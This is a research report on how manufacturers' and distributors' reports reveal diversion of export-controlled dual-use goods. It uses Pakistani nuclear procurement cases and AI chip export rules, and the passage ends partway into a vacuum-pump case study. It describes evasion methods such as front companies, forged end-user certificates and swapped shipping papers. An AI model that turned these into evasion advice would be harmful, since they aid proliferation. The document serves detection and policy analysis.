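# Manufacturer and distributor reports as a source of intelligence on diverted goods

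## What is diversion, and what can a supplier see?

Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or use other than the one declared, in breach of export controls, the laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, or goods for certain uses, abroad. Many of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or weapons uses. The civilian trade in them is large and mostly innocent, so governments rarely ban it outright and instead look at the end user, the person or organisation that finally uses the goods. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, whether a sale from the United States needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. A buyer who expects a refusal can lie about any of these. The usual way to lie about the end user is through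 a front company, a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real end user.

Companies that make and sell controlled goods often see such purchases before any government does, and some of them tell an authority about a suspicious enquiry, order or customer. This is called a supplier report. These reports are valuable because secret programmes have to buy goods, and many traces of that buying are in the emails of sales departments. Albright, Brannan and Stricker point out in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan* that most states building nuclear weapons have depended heavily on equipment, materials and know-how from overseas, and they count "corporate vigilance" among the first lines of defence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes around the world, has worked on the same assumption. In *Unfair Trade*, Tarvainen (2009),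 then head of the agency's nuclear trade analysis unit, explained that a hidden programme must buy sensitive items on the open market and so leaves traces there.

### One order, from enquiry to repair

In an invented example, a secret uranium enrichment plant needs sixty frequency converters, electrical devices that set the speed of a motor. Textile mills use them to run spinning machines, and enrichment plants use them to run gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate out the form of uranium that bombs need. The plant's buyer knows that no European manufacturer will knowingly supply the plant, so the buyer goes through a trading company in a Gulf port. The trading company asks for the converters in its own name and says they are for a local textile mill, which exists but has ordered nothing. The trading company is the front company, the mill is the declared end user and the plant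 is the real end user.

The manufacturer first receives an enquiry, which is a request for a price or for availability made before any order. It may be a four-line email, but it gives the sales engineer the trading company's name and address, the model, the quantity and the specification. If the specification calls for an output frequency several times higher than a spinning machine needs, the people who designed the converter will notice, but hardly anyone else would. At this point no money has changed hands, nobody has applied for a licence, and no goods have moved for a customs officer to inspect. An intelligence agency knows of the enquiry only if it already watches the trading company or the plant.

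If the manufacturer refuses or ignores the enquiry, the record of it stays in the manufacturer's own files. The buyer has probably written to several other makers too, and each holds one email that means little alone. Trade statistics don't capture these enquiries, because they count only goods that crossed a border. *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) describes how IAEA analysts use both enquiries and trade statistics. Several member states voluntarily pass on the original details of enquiries that reached specialist suppliers in their countries, while import and export figures come from public databases arranged by customs code. These codes are broad, and the international code for frequency converters also covers phone chargers. An enquiry identifies the item far more exactly, although Marinova notes that it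 may misstate what the item is for.

If the manufacturer decides to quote, it has to ask, for ordinary commercial reasons, what machine the converters will drive, what the mains voltage is and who will install them. A real mill answers in an afternoon. The trading company may stall or send inconsistent answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, publishes a list of red flags, which are signs that the end user or use declared in an enquiry or order may be false. Two of them apply at this stage: a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, and one who does not know how the product performs but wants it anyway. Often the buyer disappears when the questions start. The salesperson treats it as a lost sale, and no authority learns that someone tried to buy centrifuge equipment.

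The order comes with documents that name a delivery address and an end user, perhaps with a signed certificate in which the "mill" promises not to pass the converters on. If the converters need a licence, the manufacturer applies for one, and a government sees the deal for the first time. But it sees the cover story, on the trading company's letterhead. The licensing officer does not have the odd email exchange that came before, unless the manufacturer attaches it. If the item is not on the control list, there may be no application at all. The Khan network, the nuclear smuggling ring whose history follows below, ordered machine tools and furnaces for a centrifuge workshop in Libya. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, observe that this equipment was not necessarily on the dual-use list but was still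 good enough for the job. The law on unlisted goods depends on what the seller knows, because "catch-all" rules require a licence when an exporter knows that the goods are for a weapons programme.

A supplier may also notice something unusual about the payment. The money for the converters may come from a third firm in a country that appears nowhere on the order, or the trading company may offer cash for something that customers normally finance. The manufacturer's accounts department can see when the payer is not the buyer, but customs officers generally cannot, because they work from the description, value and consignee on the export declaration.

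A sale enters the customs record only when the goods ship, and the entry may be accurate but incomplete, showing sixty frequency converters sent to a trading company in a Gulf port. In other cases even the description is false. US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers passed AI chips through customs as "adapters", a label that could not have misled the firm that sold the chips. The seller of the converters may notice that the final destination on the papers is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and has no use for converters. But neither the manufacturer nor its government can see what happens after the port, when the trading company repacks the crates and sends them on under new documents. The Khan network did much the same with parts made to order. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes workshops that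 sent finished centrifuge components to Dubai under false end-user certificates, to be repackaged and shipped on to Libya. The government of the transit country may not know either. Tarvainen wrote that trade controls in free-trade zones "may be minimal at best".

The supplier's next chance to see where the goods are comes at installation, if at all. The manufacturer would normally send a technician to connect and test sixty converters for a spinning hall, and the technician would see within minutes whether there was a mill. The trading company therefore declines the visit, although the price includes it, and that refusal is another of the signs on the BIS list. A government could learn as much from an end-use check, which is a visit or enquiry to confirm that exported goods are at the place and with the party named in the papers. But someone would have to choose this shipment from all the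 others, and nothing in its papers stands out.

Suppose a converter fails two years after it was sold. Someone in a third country requests a spare part from an address the manufacturer has never seen, and quotes the serial number. The service department looks it up and finds that the company sold the unit to a textile mill on the Gulf. The authorities closed their file when the goods left port, so the service department may be the first outside the smuggling chain able to tell that the unit was diverted. BIS guidance also treats a request to service an item whose licence history is uncertain as a red flag, which the company must resolve before it does the work.

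The manufacturer in this example sells direct, which makes diversion easier to detect. If it sold through a distributor, a company that buys from a manufacturer and sells to resellers or end users, no single firm would hold all the information. The distributor would get the emails and the payment, the manufacturer would see a bulk order from a familiar customer, and either might receive the service request.

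### Fill, refuse or report

At any point before shipment, the manufacturer can fill the order, refuse it without telling the authorities, or refuse it and report it.

Filling the order can be lawful. Under the BIS guidance, a seller that sees no red flags may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. If a red flag appears, the seller must inquire, and may go ahead with the sale if it finds a good explanation. Companies may not avoid this duty by telling their sales staff not to ask questions, which the guidance calls self-blinding. A filled order leaves records with the government, but those records show a sale to a textile mill.

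Under the same guidance, a seller whose doubts persist should either "refrain from the transaction" or send BIS the relevant information, in a licence application or another form that BIS specifies, and wait. A company can therefore follow the guidance by dropping the order without telling anyone.

Silent refusal keeps the converters out of the plant for the time being and keeps the company out of trouble, and Tarvainen counts a decision not to supply as an added layer of defence against proliferation. But the buyer can still try elsewhere. The trading company now knows which question it answered badly, and it can write to the next manufacturer with a lower frequency on the form, a smaller quantity and a better story about the mill. That manufacturer will not know about the first enquiry. Governments address a similar problem by sharing their refusals. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group,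 the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, tell one another when they deny a licence, so that a buyer rejected by one country does not succeed in another. Competing manufacturers have no such routine, and if a company turns away an enquiry before anyone applies for a licence, its government has no denial to share.

Of the three courses, only reporting gives the authority anything beyond the buyer's own account. One email about sixty converters proves little and may well be innocent. If another manufacturer reports an email with the same telephone number but a different mill, the two begin to look like a purchasing campaign, and the specifications suggest what it is for. The authority can then warn other manufacturers, stop a later shipment or watch where the trading company turns next. This is why the IAEA asked states for what Tarvainen calls "unfulfilled procurement enquiries"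 as well as for licence denials.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

The longest record of such reports comes from nuclear purchasing. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan built a buying network to supply Pakistan's gas centrifuge programme, using sensitive information he had stolen or otherwise acquired in Europe. Pakistan's industry was too weak to make the machines alone, so he relied on foreign businessmen, experts and suppliers, mostly European. Over time he and his associates turned the import business into an export business. Iran became the first major customer in 1987. Libya bought twenty assembled centrifuges in 1997 and later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. Each of these needed roughly a hundred different components, so the order came to about a million parts. North Korea also received centrifuge technology, though Albright and Hinderstein found little firm information about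 how much. Some of the firms that made or supplied the goods knowingly took part in the scheme, while others did not know who their real customers were.

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but two decades later they still knew only part of his network. The network ended in October 2003, when American and British intelligence, with German and Italian help, redirected a ship called the BBC China to Italy and seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and opened its records. Pakistan arrested Khan early in 2004, and he confessed to selling to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

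### The controls on AI chips

The second setting is much newer. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The policy has changed several times since. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip from the American company Nvidia. Beijing has since restricted imports of the chip. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in November it was no longer shipping chips of that generation to China under licence, after sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October.

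The current rules date from 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A seller now also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. The end user is harder for a chip seller to establish than in the case of the converters,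 because the chips can be where the paperwork says they are while the customer using them logs in from another country.

Congress may tighten the controls again. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills that would further restrict chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bills' backers want them in the year-end defence package, which has not yet become law.

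## What did suppliers report about Pakistan's nuclear orders?

Pakistan's nuclear purchases began decades before the trade in AI chips, and governments have since released many of their files on them. In those files, manufacturers seldom raised the alarm. Four cases are documented well enough to compare, involving the manufacturers Emerson, EG&G, Carpenter Technology and PerkinElmer. Only Emerson demonstrably volunteered a report about a Pakistani order, in 1980, after the British government had blocked its previous sale. An anonymous source was the first to report the PerkinElmer order. In the other two cases, the published papers do not show who reported the order first.

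Two Pakistani organisations placed the orders. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta enriched uranium, while the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) worked on reactors, their fuel and the bomb itself, including the trigger. The fullest account of their German purchases is Ricke's *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* (2012), also published in English as *Pakistan's Rise to Nuclear Power and the Contribution of German Companies*. Ricke, who worked in German customs investigation from 1989 to 2006, relies mainly on criminal judgments. He writes that Khan joined the PAEC when he returned to Pakistan in December 1975, fell out with its chairman and set up his own laboratory in July 1976, with a large budget and direct access to the prime minister. Both organisations used front companies, so a seller could rarely tell which one was behind an order. The goods are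 still a fair guide to the buyer. Inverters and special steel were probably for Khan's centrifuges, and fast switches, beryllium and tritium were probably for the PAEC.

### Emerson's inverters

Inverters are the frequency converters in the invented example above. Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, the Swindon arm of an American company, had reason to know what they could be used for because it supplied them to Britain's enrichment plant at Capenhurst.

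British officials heard of Pakistan's interest as early as 1975. Nonproarchive's *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an online summary of a British government letter, shows that British Nuclear Fuels, the state company that ran Capenhurst, had taken some action on the matter by 4 September. In October, on the sidelines of a security meeting of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium, Dutch officials mentioned that Pakistan had approached Emerson. Khan's laboratory did not yet exist, so the buyer was most likely the PAEC, which had a small centrifuge project. It is unclear how British Nuclear Fuels found out. Emerson may have mentioned the approach to a customer that used the same equipment, in which case the earliest trace of the affair would be an informal supplier report. But the news could equally have come from the Dutch or from an intelligence agency.

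The first order still went through. According to a British embassy note of March 1978, attached to Locke's (1978) State Department memorandum *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, British officials learnt in 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters from Emerson for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. They had reasons to suspect a centrifuge plant, but found no power in British law to stop the export and did nothing. Ricke, citing a 1979 *Der Spiegel* article, describes what was probably the same deal, in which 31 inverters were sold through a German firm called Team Industries for about DM 2.15 million and flown from London straight to Rawalpindi.

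By the time of the embassy note, Emerson had received a second enquiry. The specification had changed slightly, and British experts were now more inclined to think that the inverters were for centrifuges. The British government also thought it had heard early enough to change the regulations before anything left the country. It asked the US government whether it regarded inverters as subject to control. Locke, a State Department official, replied that they might fall within the spirit of the international rules. Khan's laboratory was by then nearly two years old, but Locke said his government had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges.

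Emerson had one American and one West German competitor for this order, but the British did not know the name of either. Their knowledge of the competition suggests a source inside the trade. Emerson's own sales staff would be the obvious candidates, since salespeople usually have some idea who else is bidding. The embassy note does not confirm this, and according to a commentary by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, historians still need to learn how Britain discovered the order.

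A rival firm may also have prompted the public alarm. In July 1978 the MP Frank Allaun asked in Parliament about inverters that Team had bought for Pakistan. Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978) records the answer that equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants had not been under control at the time but now was. Allaun also alerted the Department of Trade. Team had handled the first order, but the second went through Weargate, a Swansea company that acted as Pakistan's supply agent. A firm that had lost such a contract would have had the knowledge and the motive to talk. But neither the parliamentary answers nor the summaries of the Foreign Office files identify Allaun's informant, so the rival's involvement is a guess.

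The government then asked Emerson to drop the contract. It covered 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, and the company refused to cancel it, according to a news item summarised in Nonproarchive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). Emerson argued that nothing in its patented design was specific to centrifuges, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113*. It said Pakistan already had similar inverters from the earlier contract, trained engineers and full technical information, and could have an ordinary electronics firm copy the inverters. It added that cancelling would cost jobs and profits and could oblige Emerson to pay the customer damages. Officials disputed the claim about copying, and a confidential note in Nonproarchive's *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) argued that Pakistan would need far longer to learn to make inverters than to buy them.

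On 9 November 1978 Britain brought inverters with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz under export control. Part of the order may already have left the country. Nonproarchive's *Page 38 from FCO 37/2114* (2023) records that a consignment had left Tilbury docks for Pakistan in August, and that Emerson told officials it had nothing to do with the contract. The government passed this on as fact in an official reply, which calls the goods a common power supply for industrial and commercial use, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023). In July 1979 Allaun told Parliament that the shipment had proved relevant to the weapons programme. The minister, Cecil Parkinson, answered that he could not account for a decision by a member of the previous government, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979). Two days later Allaun said that a third of the order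 had been shipped before the ban and that the rest stood finished in the factory, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). Parkinson's replies neither confirm nor deny this, so the claim rests on Allaun's word. If Allaun was right, the government had checked a suspicious shipment by asking the seller and had been given a wrong answer.

Britain also approached other countries that made inverters, to stop Pakistan from moving the order to one of them. The same confidential note gives two reasons, non-proliferation and the risk that the British manufacturer would lose the business to a foreign competitor. The replies were mostly encouraging, but Japan said it could not control inverters at the time, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114*. In December 1978 the CIA judged that the effort had not been enough and that Pakistan might still get the main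 parts it lacked.

Nonproarchive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) describes a 1980 meeting at which Emerson itself told the Department of Energy about a possible new order for inverters for Pakistan. Emerson reminded the officials how much it had lost on the Weargate contract. It said it was willing to fill the new order but understood how bad this would look if it became known. The officials agreed to study the technical details and the likely end use. They also discussed amending the control order, which suggests that the new inverters fell outside the controlled range and that Emerson could have shipped them without asking anyone. This is the clearest supplier report in the four cases, but Emerson was also seeking political cover after a ban and questions in Parliament.

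### Krytrons for the PAEC

A krytron is a very fast electrical switch that can set off the detonators of a nuclear weapon. In July 1984 US customs agents at Houston airport arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who had tried to buy 50 krytrons and smuggle them out of the country. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, published the declassified American papers on the case. Documents held by the prosecution linked Vaid to S.A. Butt, a PAEC official who, according to Ricke, ran purchasing from the Pakistani embassy in Paris until 1985. One State Department memorandum mentions a connection between Vaid and Khan's laboratory, but the PAEC was responsible for the trigger, and the link to Butt is firmer.

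Burr's papers do not establish whether EG&G, the American company that made the krytrons, alerted the authorities. They concern the prosecution and the political trouble that followed. Burr's summary of a February 1985 *New York Times* article on the case by the journalist Seymour Hersh describes a concerted government effort to track Vaid, but not what prompted it. A call from the manufacturer would be a natural start to such an effort, but this is only a supposition.

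The government made poor use of the lead, whoever gave it. The prosecutors in Houston did not grasp the importance of the papers that tied Vaid to Butt, and they agreed to a plea bargain under which Vaid was only deported. The State Department later said it did not learn of the evidence until the case was over. Arch Turrentine, a senior official at the US arms control agency, found Hersh's critical article generally accurate. He thought some in the State Department might have been reluctant to press the case because they feared upsetting Pakistan, then the main channel for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Congress responded in August 1985 with the Solarz amendment, which threatened to cut off aid to countries that illegally bought American goods for nuclear weapons.

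### Carpenter's steel

The next large case tested that law. In September 1986 Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani businessman in Canada, began looking for 25 tonnes of grade 350 maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. He was buying for Multinational Inc., a firm in Pakistan run by a retired brigadier, Inam ul-Haq. Pakistan's president, General Zia, later told Michael Armacost of the State Department that such steel had twenty or more uses. Armacost answered that the only apparent use for this grade was in a gas centrifuge. The exchange is in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

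The manufacturer was Carpenter Technology, a steelmaker in Pennsylvania. Wilson Center's *United States v. Arshad Pervez, Criminal Number 87-00283, Exhibit List* (1987), the prosecution's inventory of evidence, outlines its dealings with Pervez. On 10 November 1986 Carpenter quoted $5.12 a pound for 50,000 pounds. Two days later Pervez telexed Inam about a search for another American manufacturer. Carpenter applied for an export licence on 12 December, and at the end of the month it lowered its quote to $4.70 a pound for 55,000 pounds. On 13 January 1987 someone videotaped a meeting between Pervez and a man named Frank Rovello. The Commerce Department issued a licence, and Carpenter's staff kept writing to Pervez about payment and chemical composition until late June. A shipping company booked a container to go from Carpenter's works to Karachi on 10 July. The last papers include an invoice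 for cancelling the booking, and agents arrested Pervez that month.

This looks very much like a company helping with a sting. Undercover agents were recording Pervez's conversations, and a manufacturer that believed the order was genuine would have had little reason to involve them. But the list does not show whether the company or the government made first contact. Carpenter may have reported the enquiry in the autumn of 1986. The licence application alone could also have alerted the Commerce Department, even if Carpenter had filed it in good faith. Or the government may already have been following the buyer, since in September 1985 the State Department had warned West Germany that Multinational was a purchasing agent for Khan's laboratory, which was then trying to buy aluminium tubes.

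A letter from the Commerce Department to Carpenter, listed as an exhibit, makes it less likely that the company spotted the problem unaided. The letter concerned exports of maraging steel and was dated 20 May 1985, sixteen months before Pervez started looking. The list gives only the letter's subject, but the date suggests that officials had briefed the firm well before the order arrived. If so, Carpenter could have recognised the order because the government had told it what to look for, which is the idea behind the outreach programmes described below.

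Pervez was also trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction. The State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that he was buying the steel for Khan's laboratory and the beryllium for the PAEC. Inam escaped arrest by leaving the United States at the last minute, and some journalists have alleged that State Department officials warned Pakistan. In December 1987 a jury found Pervez guilty on five of eight counts, including false statements about the end use of the steel. He won a retrial because of a later Supreme Court decision on entrapment in another case. In 1990 he avoided the retrial by pleading no contest to the illegal export of beryllium, and was released for time served. The steel was never shipped to Karachi, though the counts about it produced no lasting conviction.

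### PerkinElmer's spark gaps

In the fourth case, the manufacturer was clearly not the first to report the order. Triggered spark gaps are high-speed switches that hospitals use in machines that break up kidney stones, and they can also detonate nuclear weapons. According to BIS's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005), in June 2003 Humayun Khan, a trader in Islamabad, asked Asher Karni, an Israeli dealer in Cape Town, to find some. Karni went to the French sales representative of PerkinElmer, the American manufacturer. The representative quoted a price but said that the sale needed an American export licence, and that Karni would have to certify that the goods would stay in South Africa and not be used for nuclear purposes.

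Karni passed this on to Humayun Khan and at first declined to go further. Humayun Khan pressed him to keep trying, and Karni turned to a New Jersey broker, who could buy from PerkinElmer as a domestic customer. BIS does not mention any report by the sales representative to any authority.

In July an anonymous source told federal agents that Karni was using the broker to get 200 spark gaps for Pakistan. The agents approached PerkinElmer, which agreed to disable the switches before supplying them. Agents tracked the first 66, which left in October, through South Africa and the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. In December, American and South African police searched the broker's and Karni's offices on the same day, and agents arrested Karni when he landed in Denver on 1 January 2004. He pleaded guilty to five felonies. The announcement does not identify the intended recipient as Khan's laboratory,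 the PAEC or anyone else.

The anonymous source could have been anybody who knew about the deal, including an employee of one of the sellers. Without the tip, the sales representative's suspicion would probably have stayed in PerkinElmer's files while another part of the company shipped the goods to New Jersey. Karni was also diverting oscilloscopes made by the American company Tektronix, which can help to test nuclear weapons. A firm in New York sent him one in March 2003. He got two more in August, after the anonymous tip about the spark gaps, and also sent these on to Pakistan. BIS does not credit any seller with a warning about the oscilloscopes. Tektronix's authorised distributor in Pakistan should have been best placed to give one, but that distributor was Humayun Khan.

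### Sellers who sold

In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), Khan said of the suppliers, "They begged us to purchase their goods." German court files contain plenty of support for his account.

Leybold-Heraeus, a leading German maker of vacuum pumps, had supplied Urenco's Dutch plant at Almelo, where Gotthard Lerch, who managed those sales, met Khan. According to Ricke, Lerch and a colleague, Otto Heilingbrunner, turned to a Swiss metalworking firm on Pakistan's behalf. The firm used Urenco documents to build vessels for heating uranium gas before it enters the centrifuges and freezing it afterwards, and the equipment went to Pakistan through France. Ricke mentions no warning from either company. A Cologne court acquitted both men in 1992 because prosecutors could not prove to the required standard that the two had taken the documents to Switzerland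 without permission and for their own gain. Lerch went to prison much later for his part in Khan's export network.

Other suppliers asked questions, but they asked the wrong people or received answers that helped the buyer. In 1984 the PAEC wanted tritium, a radioactive gas that increases the force of a nuclear explosion. Rudolf Ortmayer, who ran the German nuclear engineering firm NTG, set out to get it through intermediaries. When one of them named Pakistan as the destination, the trader who was to supply the gas contacted the German licensing office. The office explained that exporting tritium to any country required a licence, and that a recipient in Pakistan would have to declare what the gas was for. The trader passed this on to another intermediary, who told Ortmayer.

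The group concluded that a licence for Pakistan was unlikely, so it invented a customer in Hong Kong. It gave the trader a forged end-user certificate, and the licensing office approved an export to Hong Kong for the manufacture of luminous paint. The group then prepared one consignment of full containers and one of empty ones, and swapped their papers. The empty containers flew to Hong Kong and the full ones to Karachi. A total of 8,000 curies of tritium reached Pakistan this way. The licensing office had been alerted by the trader's question that the tritium was for Pakistan. It treated the question as one about paperwork, so the main result was that the smugglers learned which destination to avoid. Both the trader and the office could have noticed later that the destination had changed.

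Much the same happened in the early 1990s with a machine for shaping centrifuge parts. Team Industries, by then a regular supplier to Khan's laboratory, asked the licensing office whether it could send the machine to a Pakistani institute. The office had doubts about the institute, so Team's managing director, Ernst Piffl, named a maker of ballpoint pens as the recipient instead. The office raised no objection, and the machine left in September 1993. Piffl was caught the following month only because customs investigators were tapping his telephone.

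Manufacturers further up the chain sometimes saw even more. In 1991 a director of Khan's laboratory and a middleman toured a German factory that made industrial cooling units, and the middleman then ordered two. The order named a chemical company in Faisalabad as the end user, but the middleman had the manufacturer deliver the units directly to a cover organisation for the laboratory in Rawalpindi. About ten years later, two suppliers, of carbon fibre and machine parts, warned a Munich exporter that his goods might need licences, which he already knew. He shipped the fibre to Pakistan labelled as glass fibre. Ricke gives no sign that any of these firms told the authorities.

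NTG's owner had dismissed Ortmayer for embezzlement but did not press charges, for fear that the illegal exports would come to light. The company doctor had also heard about the exports, and in February 1988 he filed a criminal complaint. Ortmayer received five years in prison. By then NTG had sent the PAEC tonnes of alloy for fuel rods, a furnace for melting uranium and equipment for handling tritium. The complaint is a supplier report only in a loose sense, since it came from an employee acting against what the company saw as its interest.

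### Leads that officials left alone

Before about 1990, a West German supplier deciding whether to report had reason to doubt that anyone would act on the report. Ricke shows that West Germany often failed to act even on tips from foreign governments, which should have counted for more than one company's suspicion.

In 1976 and 1977 Albrecht Migule, a businessman in Freiburg, contracted to supply Pakistan with a complete plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. According to journalists cited by Ricke, one of his negotiating partners was an official of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. The equipment left Germany in 62 shipments between May 1977 and April 1980, declared as machinery for a chemical factory. Customs officials did not recognise what it was, and they lent Migule a warehouse.

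The CIA came across German engineers at the site in the spring of 1979. Washington told Bonn at once but gave no company names until June 1980, and Britain sent a similar warning in July. The economics ministry saw no need to act. In September an official noted that the licensing office had never heard of the firm, because it had neither applied for a licence nor written to the office. A firm that exported without licences would be expected to have no record there. After another British message the ministry ordered an audit, and the regional finance office then opened proceedings for a fine. Prosecutors became involved only after the magazine *Stern* published the story in 1981. Migule received an eight-month suspended sentence.

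The Leybold affair moved at a similar pace. Government departments agreed in September 1986 to seek a prosecution. A *Stern* reporter gave customs his findings in February 1987, and investigators searched the company's offices on 27 April, one day before the magazine's report was due. Heinz Mebus, an engineer and old friend of Khan who had helped Migule, attracted suspicion for more than ten years. The authorities put him under surveillance only in October 1992, weeks before he died.

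Germany tightened its export controls around 1990 after several scandals, including one over a poison gas factory in Libya. It widened its licensing rules, raised penalties and gave customs investigators the power to intercept communications. The later German cases relied more on those interceptions and on searches of company files than on information suppliers volunteered.

### The Libyan orders

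Khan's sales to Libya would have given suppliers many chances to raise the alarm, since the network was buying materials and having parts made in several countries at once. One supplier whose papers have become public is Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer. It sold aluminium to SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop that made centrifuge parts for the network. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, obtained several hundred documents in 2004 and reproduced a sample in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010).

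The documents date from 2001 and 2002 and look like ordinary business correspondence. Bikar invoiced SCOPE for partly machined tubes, asked its parent company to hurry a delivery, and complained to a Swiss broker that about a fifth of a batch of Russian tubes was substandard. SCOPE had sent Bikar drawings of 15 faulty tubes to support the complaint, so Bikar knew the alloy, the exact dimensions and how much SCOPE cared about quality. Some of the tubes were made of a high-strength aluminium that is on nuclear control lists and usually needs a licence. These details gave a seller with reason to be suspicious plenty of information, but they don't prove that Bikar knew what the parts were for. The sample contains no report to an authority.

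The *Los Angeles Times* history of the network's collapse doesn't mention a supplier report about the Libyan orders either, though one may exist in a closed file. American and British intelligence had evidence by April 2000 that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, and over the next two years they identified the customer as Libya. Their information probably came mostly from intercepted telephone calls and emails, according to the newspaper. In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip about a shipment that was about to leave Malaysia, which led to the seizure of the BBC China. The newspaper does not name the source of the tip. It may have come from inside the network, because Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who bought aluminium from Bikar for SCOPE, was also working for the CIA by 2003, according to Swiss prosecutors.

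### What the cases leave out

The table sets the main cases side by side, with the likely buyer where there is evidence for one.

| Item | Who spoke first | Official response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson inverters, 1976–78 (Khan's laboratory) | Unknown | None in 1976; export control in November 1978 | First order delivered; part of the second too, according to Allaun |
| Emerson inverters, 1980 (buyer unclear) | Emerson | Technical review | Unknown |
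| Krytrons, 1984 (PAEC) | Unknown | Arrest, then a plea bargain | Vaid deported |
| Tritium, mid-1980s (PAEC) | The trader, as a licensing question | Advice on the rules | Delivered under false papers |
| NTG's exports, to 1987 (PAEC) | Company doctor, after delivery | Prosecution | Five years in prison for Ortmayer |
| Maraging steel, 1986–87 (Khan's laboratory) | Unknown; officials had written to Carpenter in 1985 | Undercover operation | Steel stopped; no lasting conviction over it |
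| Spark gaps, 2003 (buyer unclear) | Anonymous source | Tracked shipment, with PerkinElmer's help | 66 disabled switches shipped; Karni pleaded guilty |
| Aluminium for SCOPE, 2001–02 (Libya) | No supplier report found | Intelligence surveillance | Aluminium delivered; centrifuge parts seized in 2003 |

These are mostly cases that reached a court, a parliament or a newspaper, so they are unrepresentative. Ricke warns that German judgments cover only a fraction of what Pakistan bought, because courts have to leave out offences that are too old and can punish only what prosecutors prove almost to certainty. The record of supplier reports is incomplete in a similar way. Suppose twenty companies report a suspicious buyer, officials follow up four of the reports, and two end in a trial. Anyone working from court files will find two reports, both useful, and may conclude that reporting works. They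 will miss the sixteen reports that officials ignored and all the companies that refused an order and told nobody.

The filter also hides some successes. If a report allows officials to block a sale before anyone has broken the law, there is nobody to prosecute. Emerson's approach in 1980 led to no trial, and historians know of it only because the British government opened the file. Police and intelligence agencies also protect their informants, so the unknown and anonymous sources in the table could include suppliers. The cases can therefore show how particular reports helped or failed, but not how often suppliers reported or what share of their reports helped.

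## How does a company recognise a suspicious order?

Most of the sellers in the Pakistani cases looked at one order at a time, and a single order usually has an innocent explanation. In late 2006 a large European maker of vacuum equipment identified two suspicious buyers by comparing enquiries sent to its different sales offices. It told the offices not to supply the buyers and notified the authorities. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes the case without naming the manufacturer or the buyers.

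### The vacuum-pump enquiries

Gas centrifuges run in a vacuum, so an enrichment plant needs pumps and has to keep repairing and replacing them. Albright and colleagues suspected Trading Company A, in Pakistan, of buying for the country's secret nuclear programme. It wanted two different sets of pumps and repair kits, and Trading Company B, in Dubai, wanted one of the same sets.

| Date in 2006 | Sender | Goods | Sales offices that received the enquiry |
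|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Company A | Set 1 | Four, in Germany, the Netherlands and France |
| 14 October | Company A | Set 2 | Germany |
| 16 October | Company B | Set 2 | Germany and Singapore |
| 19 October | Company A | Set 1 | One more in Europe |
| 1 November | Company A | Set 2 | Germany |

That makes nine enquiries in under three weeks, or eight if a caption in the study is right that only four offices received the enquiry for set 1.

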